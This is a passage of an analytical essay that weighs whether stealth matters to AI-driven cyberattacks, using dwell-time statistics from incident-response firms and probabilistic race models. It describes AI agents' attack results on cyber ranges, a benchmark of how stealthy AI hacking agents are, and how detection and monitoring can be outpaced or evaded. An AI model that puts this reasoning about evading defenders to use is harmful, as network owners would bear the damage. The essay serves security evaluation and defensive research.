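# Does stealth matter to the risk from AI cyberattacks? What time-to-detection data show

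## Dwell time, stealth and the two views

Intruders in an organisation's computer network usually go unnoticed for some time. Security firms that investigate break-ins call this period dwell time, defined as the number of days between the first evidence of a compromise and its detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Dwell time matters because defenders can't remove an intruder they haven't noticed, and much of the damage happens before detection.

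Until recently the intruders were people. AI agents, which are AI models that run tools and take many steps toward a goal with little or no human direction, can now do a good part of the same work. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some tests have also found that such agents are noisy, meaning that their actions produce many signals that a working monitoring system could flag.

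Because a typical intruder has days before anyone notices, some people conclude that stealth hardly matters and that AI attackers that are easy to notice are already dangerous. Others think stealth matters a great deal because the worst operations depend on hiding. To judge between these views, one has to know what the time measurements used for intrusions cover.

### One ordinary intrusion

The example below follows a hypothetical manufacturer with 200 employees. Most of the timings come from Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which reviews 661 incidents that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Of these, 84% were at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The example is a composite because the figures describe different sets of cases.

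At nine on Monday evening, an intruder logs in with an employee's stolen password. (Some form of identity compromise was behind two thirds of Sophos' cases.) Within half an hour, the intruder has moved from the first machine to another. About 3.4 hours after entry, the intruder tries to break into Active Directory, the Microsoft service that holds a company's accounts and permissions. Whoever controls it can reach nearly everything else. Early on Friday, about 79 hours after entry, the intruder copies the customer database to an outside server. Detection comes almost two hours later, when someone notices an alert. Staff then cut the intruder off, which is called containment, by disabling the stolen account and disconnecting the affected machines, but the database has already been stolen.

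| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | In this intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | First foothold | Movement onto another machine | About half an hour |
| Hand-off time | One group's initial access | Transfer to a second group that continues the attack | None, since one group did everything |
| Time to objective | Entry to the network | The goal, here theft of the database | About 79 hours |
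| Dwell time | First evidence of compromise | Detection | About 81 hours |

The half-hour breakout is close to the 29-minute average that CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, reported for financially motivated criminals in 2025. The fastest breakout it reported took 27 seconds.

Hand-off time applies when criminals split the work between two groups. The first group gets in, often by tricking an employee into running something harmful, and the second follows with ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the criminals can demand payment. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) put the median hand-off time at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now tends to install the second group's tools during the initial infection, whereas it used to sell the access later on an underground market. The hand-off is only the point at which the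 second group could begin, and that group may then wait as long as it likes.

Time to objective needs the most care because it refers to the time an attacker needs, while investigators can observe only the time an attacker took. Sophos thinks the two are now close and that intruders are probably moving as fast as they can. Other firms' extreme cases suggest that intruders could still move faster. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives 72 minutes from entry to data theft in the fastest cases among more than 750, and CrowdStrike saw one theft begin within four minutes of entry. An attacker working at that pace could have stolen the manufacturer's data before midnight on Monday.

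We also can't tell from dwell time who won, because either a quick defender or a quick attacker can make it short. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim learned of the compromise from the attackers themselves, so dwell time ended when the attackers were ready to ask for money. The outcome depends on whether the attacker reaches the objective before the defender has both detected and contained the intrusion.

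### What "stealth" runs together

The kind of stealth that matters for that race is reaching an objective without the defender noticing in time to stop it. In ordinary use the word has at least three meanings, and arguments about AI attackers go wrong when they switch between them.

An intruder may produce few signals. Mandiant's clearest examples involve BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that preserves an intruder's access) that spies have placed on network appliances. These appliances cannot run endpoint detection and response (EDR), the software many organisations rely on to record activity on computers and to flag or block suspicious behaviour, so defenders can see little of what the intruder does. Dwell time in the BRICKSTORM cases averaged 393 days.

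Or the intruder may produce plenty of signals that nobody acts on. Palo Alto Networks found in many of its investigations that the logs already contained the evidence, but it was scattered across different tools and the security team had to piece it together by hand. Mandiant describes cases where staff treat alerts about minor malware as routine, and the malware turns out to be the first stage of a ransomware attack. Sophos found that criminals launched 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours, when alerts are more likely to go unread. None of this requires much skill at hiding, so even a noisy attack can count as stealthy if it hits a firm where nobody reads the alerts over the weekend.

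Finally, an intruder may hide who they are. Sophos could not name the attacker in 84% of its data-theft cases, even though its dataset includes only thefts that were discovered. Anonymity affects whether anyone can punish or deter the attacker, but it has no direct effect on dwell time. An AI agent could be easy to detect and still be anonymous.

So only the number of signals and the defender's response to them affect how long an intruder lasts. The number of signals depends heavily on the attacker's skill, which an AI developer can test in a laboratory. The response varies enormously between victims. "AI agents are noisy" is a claim about signals alone, so how reassuring it is depends on how the victim responds to them.

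### The speed view and the stealth view

The view that noisy attacks are enough, which one can call the speed view, runs as follows.

1. Typical defenders take days to detect an intrusion and need further time to contain it.
2. Attackers can do serious harm within hours, and sometimes within minutes.
3. AI makes each attempt faster and cheaper, so that one operator can attack many organisations at once.
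4. An attacker who can profit from almost any victim can afford to fail against most of them.
5. Therefore noisy AI attacks at scale suffice for serious harm, and an AI system's inability to hide is little comfort.

The argument depends on the fourth premise more than it seems to. Suppose defenders stop a noisy agent at 95 of every 100 organisations. An operator who tries 10,000 organisations still succeeds at 500. The wages spent on the 9,500 failures would alone ruin a human crew, but an operator could afford those failures if AI makes each attempt cheap enough.

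The speed view's weak point is its first premise. The median dwell time of 14 days comes from actual intrusions, many by attackers who were trying to keep quiet, so it doesn't show how long a noisy attacker would last. Kutscher attributes the latest rise in the median to attackers' growing skill at evading defences. A noisy agent in the same networks might last an hour, or might trip an automatic block in its first minute. The speed view therefore depends on noisy attackers in particular going unanswered for long enough. Palo Alto Networks' finding about unread evidence supports this for "many" cases, though the company gives no figure. Operating at scale also makes an attacker's method easier to recognise, since security companies have thousands of chances to spot one that turns up at thousands of firms. Sophos similarly suggests that speed and volume, especially in unskilled hands, create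 noise that defenders can use.

The stealth view starts from the harm and works backwards.

1. The gravest harms come from high-consequence operations: attacks that could cause national-scale harm, such as long-term espionage, disruption of critical infrastructure or theft of strategic secrets.
2. These operations need months of access, or access that the attacker holds in reserve until a chosen moment.
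3. The organisations worth attacking in this way tend to have active defenders, people or programs that watch a network during an attack and respond to it.
4. Noise leads an active defender to contain the intruder, and the access ends.
5. Therefore an AI system that cannot hide cannot carry out the gravest operations, and stealth is the capability to watch.

Spies behave as the second premise predicts. Kutscher gives a median dwell time of 122 days for espionage cases, against 14 for all cases together, and describes espionage groups as optimising for persistence where criminals optimise for immediate impact. But the premise fits some of its own examples better than others. Reading a ministry's mail for a year requires lasting access, whereas stealing a strategic secret that fits in one file may take minutes, and the thief keeps the file even if the theft is then detected. The third premise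 is weaker still. A regional water utility may matter a great deal to the people who depend on it, yet have nobody monitoring its network at night. Even an organisation with good monitoring on its computers may have none on its network appliances, where Mandiant keeps finding BRICKSTORM.

Stated this carefully, the two views need not conflict, as long as the speed view's "serious harm" and the stealth view's "gravest harms" refer to different cases. Noise could leave a wave of ransomware through small manufacturers unaffected but end a hidden presence in a defence ministry. The views conflict over the cases in between, which are important targets with poor defences and well-defended targets where an attacker needs only minutes to achieve the objective. They also conflict over priorities, since a government that accepts only the stealth view may treat a noisy but capable model as tolerable.

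Evidence on those middle cases would separate the two views. The cleanest experiment would send the same AI agent into the same network twice, once with nobody watching and once with an active defender who can cut it off. If the success rate barely changed, the agent would be fast enough to succeed despite detection, which would count against the stealth view, at least for that kind of target. If the success rate collapsed, noise would be making attacks fail, and if a quieter agent then won back the lost successes, stealth would be the missing ability. For the reasons given above, dwell time alone can't settle the question with real incidents, which would also need data on how often noisy AI intruders reached their objective before containment, sorted by how well the victim was watching.

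*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports a partial version of the experiment, in which AI attackers faced an AI defender and were instructed to work slowly, blend in with normal traffic and leave few traces. The attackers still scanned machines and guessed passwords in bulk, and the defender readily picked up the resulting alerts. The paper cautions that its results therefore probably overestimate how well the defender would detect an attacker that was actually stealthy. Detecting an intruder also does not guarantee stopping it, since the paper reports that the outcome depended on the scenario and on the quality of the defender's actions, not just on having a defender present.

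### What a pass-or-fail test leaves out

A test that records only whether an attack succeeded leaves out most of this. Mythos Preview completed its attack on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defence. AISI estimates that the range, "The Last Ones", would take a human about 20 hours to complete. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and by May 2026 the best result had reached 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

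The range had no active defenders, and the model lost no points for actions that would have triggered an alert. AISI rightly concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that the result leaves open whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

Scoring an agent's progress in more detail does not show how visible the agent was along the way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which also uses *The Last Ones*, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each one an agent reaches, so its scores measure only how far the agent got.

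An AI agent's success rate on hacking tasks does not show how stealthy it was. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) ran eight AI models as agents on 14 small hacking tasks, with no instruction for or against stealth, and had a panel of three AI models judge the full record of each run. The agents solved the task in 68.4% of 771 runs. They solved it and were judged stealthy in 43.8% of runs, and solved it without being judged stealthy in 24.5%. On one task the agents succeeded in 70.4% of runs, slightly above the overall rate, but the panel judged none of those successes stealthy.

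These are not detection rates, because no live defender took part. The panel's definition of stealth also includes avoiding destructive changes and leaving no identifying marks, so it mixes caution and anonymity with producing few signals. The panel could fail an agent for deleting a record that no monitoring system would have flagged. The results therefore can't settle whether the speed view is right about the noisy successes or whether, as the stealth view holds, a capable defender would have ended them early. To find out, a tester has to put a defender in the network and record when the alarm goes off, when containment follows, and how far the agent has got by then.

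## What incident-response records show

The 14-day median is the latest in a series that goes back to 2011, which Mandiant compiles from its own investigations and publishes every year in *M-Trends*. The 2026 edition covers what Kutscher calls targeted attack activity, which Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours investigating between 1 January and 31 December 2025. Back-calculating from the published percentages suggests a total of about 412 investigations, of which 54 involved ransomware. At about 1,200 hours per case, Mandiant should know a great deal about each intrusion, but several of the medians below are based on a few dozen cases or fewer.

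### How Mandiant dates an intrusion

Investigators normally arrive late and have to work out when the intrusion began. They count dwell time from the earliest malicious activity they can find evidence of, so if the oldest traces are gone, the recorded dwell time is shorter than the real one. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs, and warns that this is too short to show how a long-term intruder first got in. Some intruders also clear the logs. Recorded dwell times are probably too short mostly for the longest intrusions.

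Dwell time ends on the day the victim first learns of the intrusion. The victim's own staff or software may notice something suspicious, an outsider such as the police or a security company may alert the victim, or the attacker may announce the intrusion, typically with a ransom note. A ransom note therefore ends dwell time even though it usually means that the defence has already failed. Dwell time also excludes the time taken to contain the intrusion, so an intruder who hasn't finished may still have hours or days left after being detected.

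### Fifteen years of medians

Kutscher gives the following global medians. Mandiant has published a separate figure for intrusions that victims detected themselves since 2015.

| Year | All cases (days) | Cases the victim detected (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – |
| 2012 | 243 | – |
| 2013 | 229 | – |
| 2014 | 205 | – |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 |
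| 2019 | 56 | 30 |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 |

The entry for 2021 covers fifteen months, from October 2020 to December 2021 (Hurley, 2022, *Dwell time dips down, but hasty hackers still have the upper hand*).

Better defence probably explains some of this long fall. The share of intrusions that victims detected themselves rose from 6% in 2011 to 52% in 2025. The share of Mandiant's cases in which victims learned of the intrusion within a week also rose, from 15% in 2018 to 41.5% in 2025.

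But the largest proportional drop in the table, from 56 days to 24 in 2020, came in a year when ransomware surged, and ransomware crews tend to finish quickly and then announce themselves. Mandiant credited the drop partly to better detection and partly to that surge, according to Security MEA's *FireEye releases the FireEye Mandiant M-Trends 2021 report*. The median rose that year in Asia-Pacific and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Mandiant's experts thought this was because more intrusions there had lasted over three years.

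### The cases of 2025

The groups in this table overlap, since a ransomware case also counts under whoever detected or announced it.

| Cases in 2025 | Share of all cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 14 days |
| Victim detected the intrusion | 52% | 9 days |
| Outsider told the victim | 34% | 25 days |
| Attacker told the victim | 14% | 7 days |
| Ransomware | 13% | 9 days |
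| Espionage | – | 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers | – | 122 days |

Few intrusions last close to 14 days. Of the cases Kutscher reports, only a fifth lasted between eight and thirty days. Two fifths ended within a week, while 38% lasted more than a month and almost 12% lasted more than six months. The median is a poor summary of these cases because it falls between the short and long intrusions, where there are few cases. A modest change in the number of short or long intrusions can therefore move it considerably.

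The gap between 9 days and 25 may partly reflect the value of a good security team. But outsiders can report only intrusions that the victim has missed, so the slow cases collect in the outsiders' group however good the teams are. Kutscher also describes the 25 days (26 in one chart) as a large increase from 11 days in 2024, but the two figures may not be comparable. The regional figures seem to count ransom notes as notifications from outside, whereas the global figure for 2025 appears to leave them out.

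The ransomware cases show most plainly why a short dwell time need not be good news. Victims who learned of the intrusion from the attacker did so after a median of 5 days. Victims who detected it themselves took 12. Nobody would conclude from this that ransom notes make a better alarm than security staff. If the attacker finishes on day five, the victim never gets a day twelve on which to notice anything, so the cases that victims detect are disproportionately those in which the attacker was slow. (Where an outsider raised the alarm the median was 8 days, but that figure rests on roughly eight cases.)

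The two medians of 122 days are separate figures that happen to match, and they describe very different intruders. North Korean IT workers take remote jobs under false or stolen identities and pass their earnings to the regime. They have real accounts and a reason to be on the network, and Kutscher describes their aim as collecting pay cheques for as long as possible. Their dwell time is how long an employer takes to discover who they really are. It has almost no bearing on how long an intruder who scans machines and guesses passwords would go undetected, but the global median includes these cases too.

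### Hand-off and breakout times

The median hand-off time fell from over eight hours to 22 seconds, which suggests that the early stages of criminal intrusions became much quicker while dwell time was rising again. Kutscher measures hand-off time from the first activity of the group that breaks in to the first activity of the group that takes over, and counts automatic events as activity. A 22-second hand-off is therefore usually the time one piece of malware takes to install another, with nobody at a keyboard.

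In one 2025 case, by Kutscher's account, defenders had nearly two hours before the second group began working manually. The group's tool arrived about 70 minutes after the initial infection, and the manual work began about 45 minutes later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives 70 minutes as the total for both intervals.

The fall in hand-off time reflects changes in how criminals do business more than faster hacking. Some groups break in first and then look for a buyer on an underground forum, which takes time. Others break in on behalf of a ransomware group for a share of the proceeds, typically 20 to 50%, or have a standing partnership in which the hand-off generally takes less than 30 seconds. The median can fall sharply when the mix of these arrangements changes, even if no group gets faster. If 45% of hand-offs take seconds and the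 rest take hours, the median is in hours, but if 55% take seconds, the median is in seconds. Hand-offs of any kind occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 4% in 2022.

A different firm, CrowdStrike, reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes for 2025. It calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. An intrusion has a breakout time only if the intruder reaches another machine, so the average leaves out cases where a defender isolated the first machine in time. It therefore doesn't show how many intruders tried to break out and failed.

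Mandiant's 14-day median is about 700 times CrowdStrike's 29-minute average, but this ratio is weak evidence that defenders are hopelessly outpaced. The two figures cover different populations, since Mandiant's median includes spies, whom CrowdStrike's average leaves out, as well as the North Korean employees. The 29 minutes also covers only the move to another machine, which is an early step, and the intruder may still need days to reach anything valuable.

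A better comparison would be between dwell time and the time attackers need to achieve their objectives, and Mandiant's data come close to this. When Google Cloud, Mandiant's parent, announced the figures for 2023, it said that Mandiant's red teams, which attack clients at their request to test them, take five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives. The median dwell time that year was 10 days. SecurityWeek concluded that attackers were still likely to succeed before anyone detected them.

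The conclusion may well be right, but the two numbers aren't enough to establish it. An average for one group of attackers and a median for another can't show how often attackers in the second group finished before they were detected. The 10-day figure also includes some intrusions that defenders didn't end, because the attackers announced them after they had already succeeded.

### Why another firm's figure is lower

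Sophos's cases, which supplied most of the timings for the hypothetical manufacturer, provide an independent check. Its typical times from entry to data theft and from theft to detection add up to about 81 hours, or a little over three days, though adding two typical times gives only a rough total. This total is less than a quarter of Mandiant's median for all cases and about a third of its median for ransomware.

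The two firms' findings may be consistent, because they come from different sets of cases. Sophos' cases come mostly from smaller organisations, which presumably attract fewer spies than the technology companies and banks that top Mandiant's client list. Sophos would therefore have fewer of the months-long cases that raise a median. The time to data theft is also based only on cases in which investigators could measure it, and the two firms cover slightly different twelve-month periods.

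The two-week figure for a typical intruder describes the organisations that hired Mandiant and the people who attacked them in 2025. Among Sophos' clients, the figure is three days. The gap is too large to treat either figure as typical of computer networks in general. The lower figure is probably the better guide for the hypothetical manufacturer, and the higher one for a defence ministry.

### Which intrusions become cases

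Mandiant can record a dwell time only after the intrusion is discovered. An intrusion that began in 2025 and is discovered in 2028 will be counted in the 2028 figures, and one that is never discovered won't be counted at all. About one of the 2025 cases had lasted five years or more, so it had been missing from several earlier editions. Undiscovered intrusions would lengthen the median if they could be counted. Most are presumably the work of the quietest attackers, so they strengthen the case that hiding works but add little to the case that a noisy attacker could succeed without hiding.

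At the other end, attacks that fail immediately rarely become cases. If security software blocks an intruder in the first minute, or an employee disconnects the infected laptop within hours, few organisations would pay an outside firm to investigate. Nobody knows how many such attempts there are, though they must greatly outnumber the 412 or so that Mandiant investigated. Including them would shorten the median, perhaps to minutes. This omission matters more than the other one for the debate about AI, because one would expect noisy attacks to fail early. The speed view's estimate of how long a noisy attacker would last therefore comes from a sample that leaves out an unknown number of attackers who were caught because they were noisy.

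Organisations that hire investigators are not typical either. Technology, finance, business services and healthcare made up more than half of the 2025 investigations that Kutscher describes. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the median dwell time. Such clients can usually afford better monitoring than small firms, which should shorten dwell time, but spies also have more reason to stay hidden in their networks for long periods. An organisation that can handle an intrusion itself has less reason to call Mandiant, so Mandiant may see a disproportionate number of difficult cases.

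Dwell time also ends when the attacker delivers a ransom note, so the attacker can choose when it ends. SecurityWeek made the same point about the 2023 figures, noting that successful ransomware attacks lower the median. If every crew that announced itself in 2025 had worked twice as fast, the global median would have stayed the same or fallen. An analyst who used dwell time to measure defence would have reported any fall as progress, although the victims would have been worse off.

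Dwell time can also overstate how long an attacker needs when the victim learns of the break-in from a ransom note. In August 2025, criminals claiming to belong to the extortion group CL0P broke into several organisations through Oracle's business software, and they sent their extortion emails in September. If a victim noticed nothing before the email arrived, its dwell time would include the weeks the criminals waited to send it.

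### How the mix of cases moves the median

Suppose a firm investigates eleven intrusions a year, and every ransomware case lasts 5 days, every data theft 12 days and every espionage case 120 days. Defenders' skill stays the same from year to year, and only the mix of cases changes.

| | Ransomware (5 days each) | Data theft (12 days each) | Espionage (120 days each) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
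| Year 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 12 days |
| Year 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 days |

The median, which is the sixth of the eleven values in order of length, falls from 12 days to 5 because the number of ransomware cases has doubled and there are fewer espionage cases. A security firm could present this drop as a dramatic improvement in detection. If both kinds of case returned to their old levels, the median would rise to 12 again, and the same firm might warn that attackers had become stealthier.

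A similar effect may explain the actual rise from 11 days to 14. Mandiant has offered two explanations. Kutscher suggests that attackers have become better at evading defences. The full edition of *M-Trends* points instead to the number of cases, such as espionage and North Korean employment fraud, in which the intruder wants lasting access. Defences that were adequate in 2024 may no longer be if attackers have become better at hiding, but a change in the mix of Mandiant's cases need not mean that anything has changed for other organisations.

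A change in the mix of cases seems to explain the published numbers better than a worldwide improvement in attackers' skill, though the evidence is not conclusive. Espionage groups rose from 8% of the attackers that Mandiant encountered in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Median time to detection rose from 6 days to 15 in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region but fell from 27 to 20 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A worldwide improvement in skill would not obviously move regions in opposite directions. Japan and the Asia-Pacific region had only about 51 cases, so a handful of long intrusions would raise its median. In some of the region's long cases, criminals studied a company for months before diverting its payments.

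One figure does suggest the opposite. The share of ransomware cases discovered within a week fell from 56.5% in 2024 to 48.1% in 2025, and a shift from ransomware to espionage can't explain a change among ransomware cases. But among 54 cases, the difference is four or five intrusions, which could easily be chance.

### Whose stealth the medians measure

A more serious problem is that the median detection times come from human intruders, who used as much stealth as they had or thought necessary. (Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches.) The speed view applies these medians to an AI agent that has much less stealth. If the agent were as stealthy as those intruders, one could allow for the missing cases and unusual clientele and still say that defenders take days to detect an intrusion.

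The intruders in the sample tried to hide. Kutscher reports that spies and North Korean workers made concerted efforts to remain undetected, and that in about a quarter of all investigations the intruder had removed evidence. Ransomware crews care less about hiding because they intend to reveal themselves eventually, but even they chose ordinary administrative tools partly because defenders are less likely to recognise their use as malicious. These efforts therefore account for some of the time between entry and detection. Without them, that time would probably be shorter, though it is unknown by how much.

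How unknown becomes clear from a comparison of two invented organisations, in both of which a quiet intruder typically lasts 14 days.

At the first organization, the monitoring system works, but the small team can look at only some of its alerts. Each alert has a 1% chance of being properly investigated, so the chance of detection reaches 50% after 69 alerts. A quiet intruder who sets off five alerts a day reaches that point in about 14 days, and a noisy agent that sets off 500 a day reaches it in about three hours and twenty minutes.

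At the second organisation, nobody reads the alerts. The organisation learns of the attack when the police call, typically after two weeks, because the stolen data takes that long to turn up for sale. The noisy agent therefore also lasts 14 days here, and would even if it set off 5,000 alerts a day.

An investigator who saw only quiet intruders would record the same median time to detection at both organisations. That median is compatible with a noisy agent going undetected for an afternoon or for a fortnight. This is the central flaw in using M-Trends to draw conclusions about AI attackers. Even a perfect record of every human intrusion would not show how long those intruders would have gone undetected had they been noisy.

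Some organisations don't read their security alerts, so they would miss even a noisy intruder. Others miss intruders who set off too few alerts to notice. In 34% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from an outsider. This shows that many security teams had missed the intruder, but not which of the two reasons applied. Palo Alto Networks found that the evidence was often already in the logs, which suggests that unread alerts are common. That finding doesn't show how often much more evidence would have made someone look.

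Spies hide more than ransomware crews and last longer, 122 days against 9. Those using the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted nearly 400 days on average. These figures don't establish that an intruder noisier than a ransomware crew would last less than 9 days, because the two groups differ in more than noise. A ransomware crew ends its own dwell time when it has finished, whereas a spy has no reason to end it. The groups also attack different organisations, and an intruder who knows that nobody is watching has less reason to be careful, so some of the noisiest intrusions may have taken place where noise was safest. The effect of noise alone might therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between 9 and 122 days.

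One of Mandiant's cases comes closer to a fair comparison, because it involves two attacks that entered the same network in the same way. An employee followed a malicious advertisement and downloaded a doctored copy of a popular program. The group behind the download passed its access to a ransomware crew, which moved through the network, stole a large amount of customer data and encrypted the victim's systems. While Mandiant was still helping the victim regain access, someone there ran another doctored program, and the same group passed its new access to a different ransomware crew. This crew also moved to other machines and created new accounts, but the security team intervened when it tried to collect passwords and information about the network, and removed it within two hours of its arrival.

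Kutscher credits the quick response to the vigilance that the earlier attack had produced. He adds that the crew's own actions prompted the response, since nobody had reacted to the download itself. This is a single case with two different crews, and few victims have Mandiant's investigators on hand when the next attacker arrives. Still, it shows that a crew using the same entry route can fail within hours once the defenders are alert.

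It also shows why the records lack such cases. Mandiant learned of the two-hour intrusion because it was already there to investigate the earlier one. If the alert team had faced the same attackers when no investigation was under way, it might have cleaned up the affected machines without telling anyone.

None of this shows that the speed view is wrong. A noisy agent doesn't need 14 days if it can do its work in the 72 minutes that the fastest human thieves took in Palo Alto Networks' cases. An agent that fast would usually finish before anyone noticed it, even at the invented organisation with the working alarm. But when the intruder is noisy, the 14-day median isn't evidence for the speed view's first premise, that typical defenders take days to detect an intrusion. The same records also support the stealth view less than they may seem to. Spies who hide last for months, but M-Trends has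 no comparison group of spies who didn't hide, so it can't show how much of their success depended on hiding.

Incident responders could supply much of the missing data by grouping their cases by how many alerts each intrusion set off before anyone acted, then reporting each group's dwell times and how often the attackers had already reached their objective. These data would still leave out intrusions that were blocked at once, but the noisiest human intrusions would be a far better guide than the global median dwell time to how long a noisy AI agent might last.

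## Models of the race between attacker and defender

Incident records can't show how long a noisy AI agent would last in a network, but simple models can show which attacks depend on that time. In *Time-based security explained*, the security writer Winn Schwartau (1998) rates a defence by the time it leaves an attacker. In his formula, a defence works when protection time exceeds detection time plus reaction time. His example is a jewellery shop whose window gives no protection. The alarm reacts within a second and the robbers expect the police to need two minutes, so they have 121 seconds to take what they can. The window would have to hold for longer than that to stop them.

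For an intruder in a network, protection time becomes the time to objective, and the reaction that counts is containment. With the clock running from entry, an attack succeeds when

time to objective < detection time + containment time.

The hypothetical manufacturer lost its database after 79 hours and detected the intruder after 81, so even containing the intruder immediately on detection would have been two hours too late.

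Applying the condition to real cases requires all three times from the same intrusion, and public data rarely include them. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, searched the 5,856 publicly reported incidents up to 2016 in the VERIS Community Database. Of the 1,795 that involved hacking or malware, only five had an exact time to data theft, and four of those also had an exact discovery time. In all four, the theft came before discovery; in one case, the theft took 2 days and discovery took 15. Four publicised breaches are too few to establish a rate, and a database of breaches tends to miss attempted thefts that defenders stopped.

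### The chance of lasting long enough

Detection and containment times vary, so a model has to be probabilistic. The simplest assumption is that the defender has the same chance of stopping an intruder in every hour the intruder remains in the network. If m is the median time until the defender stops the intruder, half of intruders last longer than m, a quarter last longer than 2m, and the chance of lasting longer than a time t is 2^(−t/m).

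| Time to objective (t) | Median time until the defender stops the intruder (m) | Chance of lasting that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14 days | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 122 days | 99.98% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 25% |
| 122 days | 14 days | 0.2% |
| 122 days | 122 days | 50% |

The 14 days is Mandiant's median dwell time for all cases, the 122 days is its median for espionage, and the 30 minutes is an invented figure for an alert defender. An intruder who needs an hour gains almost nothing by becoming quiet enough to raise the median time to detection from 14 days to 122. With the same improvement, an intruder who needs 122 days goes from near-certain failure to an even chance of success. Stealth also matters in a one-hour attack if the defender is quick. Against the alert defender, the attack succeeds 25% of the time, but an intruder quiet enough to raise the median to four hours would succeed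 84% of the time.

Using dwell time for m understates the attacker's chances because dwell time leaves out containment. For a noisy agent, it also overstates them, because it assumes that the agent is as stealthy as Mandiant's human intruders. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

The time containment takes matters most in short attacks. Suppose the alert defender takes a median of 30 minutes to detect intruders and then always needs 45 minutes to contain them. A one-hour attack fails only if the defender detects it in the first 15 minutes, so its chance of success is 71%, compared with 25% if containment were immediate. Farhang and Grossklags had usable containment times for 58 incidents. Containment took about 10 days on average, and a day or less in 22% of the incidents. They suspect that many organisations reported their recovery time instead, so cutting off the intruder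 may have been quicker.

The assumption that the chance of discovery is constant is also only roughly right. Farhang and Grossklags found 150 exact discovery times, with an average of 198 days. If the chance had been constant, victims would have discovered about 10% of these intrusions within 20 days and 63% by day 198. They actually discovered 23% and 72%. The true share of early discoveries was probably higher, because the calculation leaves out entries that give only a unit such as "seconds" or "minutes". In a separate list of 34 incidents with both discovery and containment times, 15 have a discovery time in seconds, minutes or hours.

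Mandiant's cases depart from the model in the other direction. With a median of 14 days, the formula predicts that about one intrusion in 8,000 would last more than six months, but almost 12% of the 2025 cases did. Differences between victims and between intruders would explain both departures, since alert victims discover many intrusions early, while quiet intruders and inattentive victims lead to very long stays. The formula therefore suits one kind of intruder facing one kind of defender, and the 0.2% in the table is not an estimate of how many real intrusions last four months.

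Speed also helps a noisy attacker less than the formula implies, because an agent that works faster may set off more alerts per hour. In the invented organisation whose team properly investigates 1% of its alerts, an agent that sets off 25 alerts on the way to its objective has a 78% chance of getting there before anyone investigates one, whether it takes an hour or a week. If it sets off 250, the chance is 8%. Working faster helps only if the agent can finish before the team can act on an alert. That can be a large advantage when containment takes hours, but not when software blocks the agent at once.

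### Many targets and shared tools

Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success against each target. An attacker who tries 50 organisations has about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50) if the attempts are independent, while an attacker who must breach one particular organisation still has a 5% chance.

If greater stealth raised the chance of success per target from 5% to 10%, the attacker with one named target would be twice as likely to succeed. For the attacker with 50 targets, the chance of at least one success would rise only from 92% to 99.5%. Its expected number of successes would double from 2.5 to 5, but it could achieve the same without more stealth by trying 100 organisations. An attacker who doesn't care which victim it gets can therefore try more targets instead of becoming stealthier.

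Real attempts are not independent, however. If all 50 organisations run the same security product, and the 5% is the chance that the attacker's method gets past it, the method will work everywhere or nowhere, and the chance of at least one success is only 5%.

Attacks in the same campaign also tend to share malware, servers and habits, so a victim that detects one can warn the others. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article on why states gain less from cyber operations than many scholars expected, Lennart Maschmeyer argues that the more systems an operation affects, the more likely one of the victims is to discover it. The next table shows how much this could matter if the attacker tries one organisation at a time, each failure has some chance of exposing enough to end the whole campaign, and successes expose nothing.

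| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts | Expected successes if the attacker plans 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 500 |
| 1% | 80% | About 5 |
| 10% | 34% | About 0.5 |
| 100% | 5% | About 0.05 |

Even a 1% chance of exposure cuts the expected number of successes from 500 to about five, because the attacker rarely gets through more than a few hundred attempts. This is a serious problem for the speed view's premise that an attacker can tolerate failing against most victims. One failure can spoil the attempts that follow, even when each attempt takes few resources.

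The table understates a fast attacker's chance of success. If all 50 attacks ran at once and finished before any warning could spread, the chance of at least one success would return to 92%. AI may make such campaigns practical. Warnings also rarely reach everyone, and some organisations that receive them do nothing. How much an attacker gains from running many attacks therefore depends on how much the attacks have in common and whether they can finish before warnings spread.

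### What an attacker loses by using a tool

Even an attack that succeeds can cost the attacker its tools. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model this loss. Their attacker holds a "resource", which is a means of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computer system, and decides in each period whether to use it or save it. Two probabilities describe the resource:

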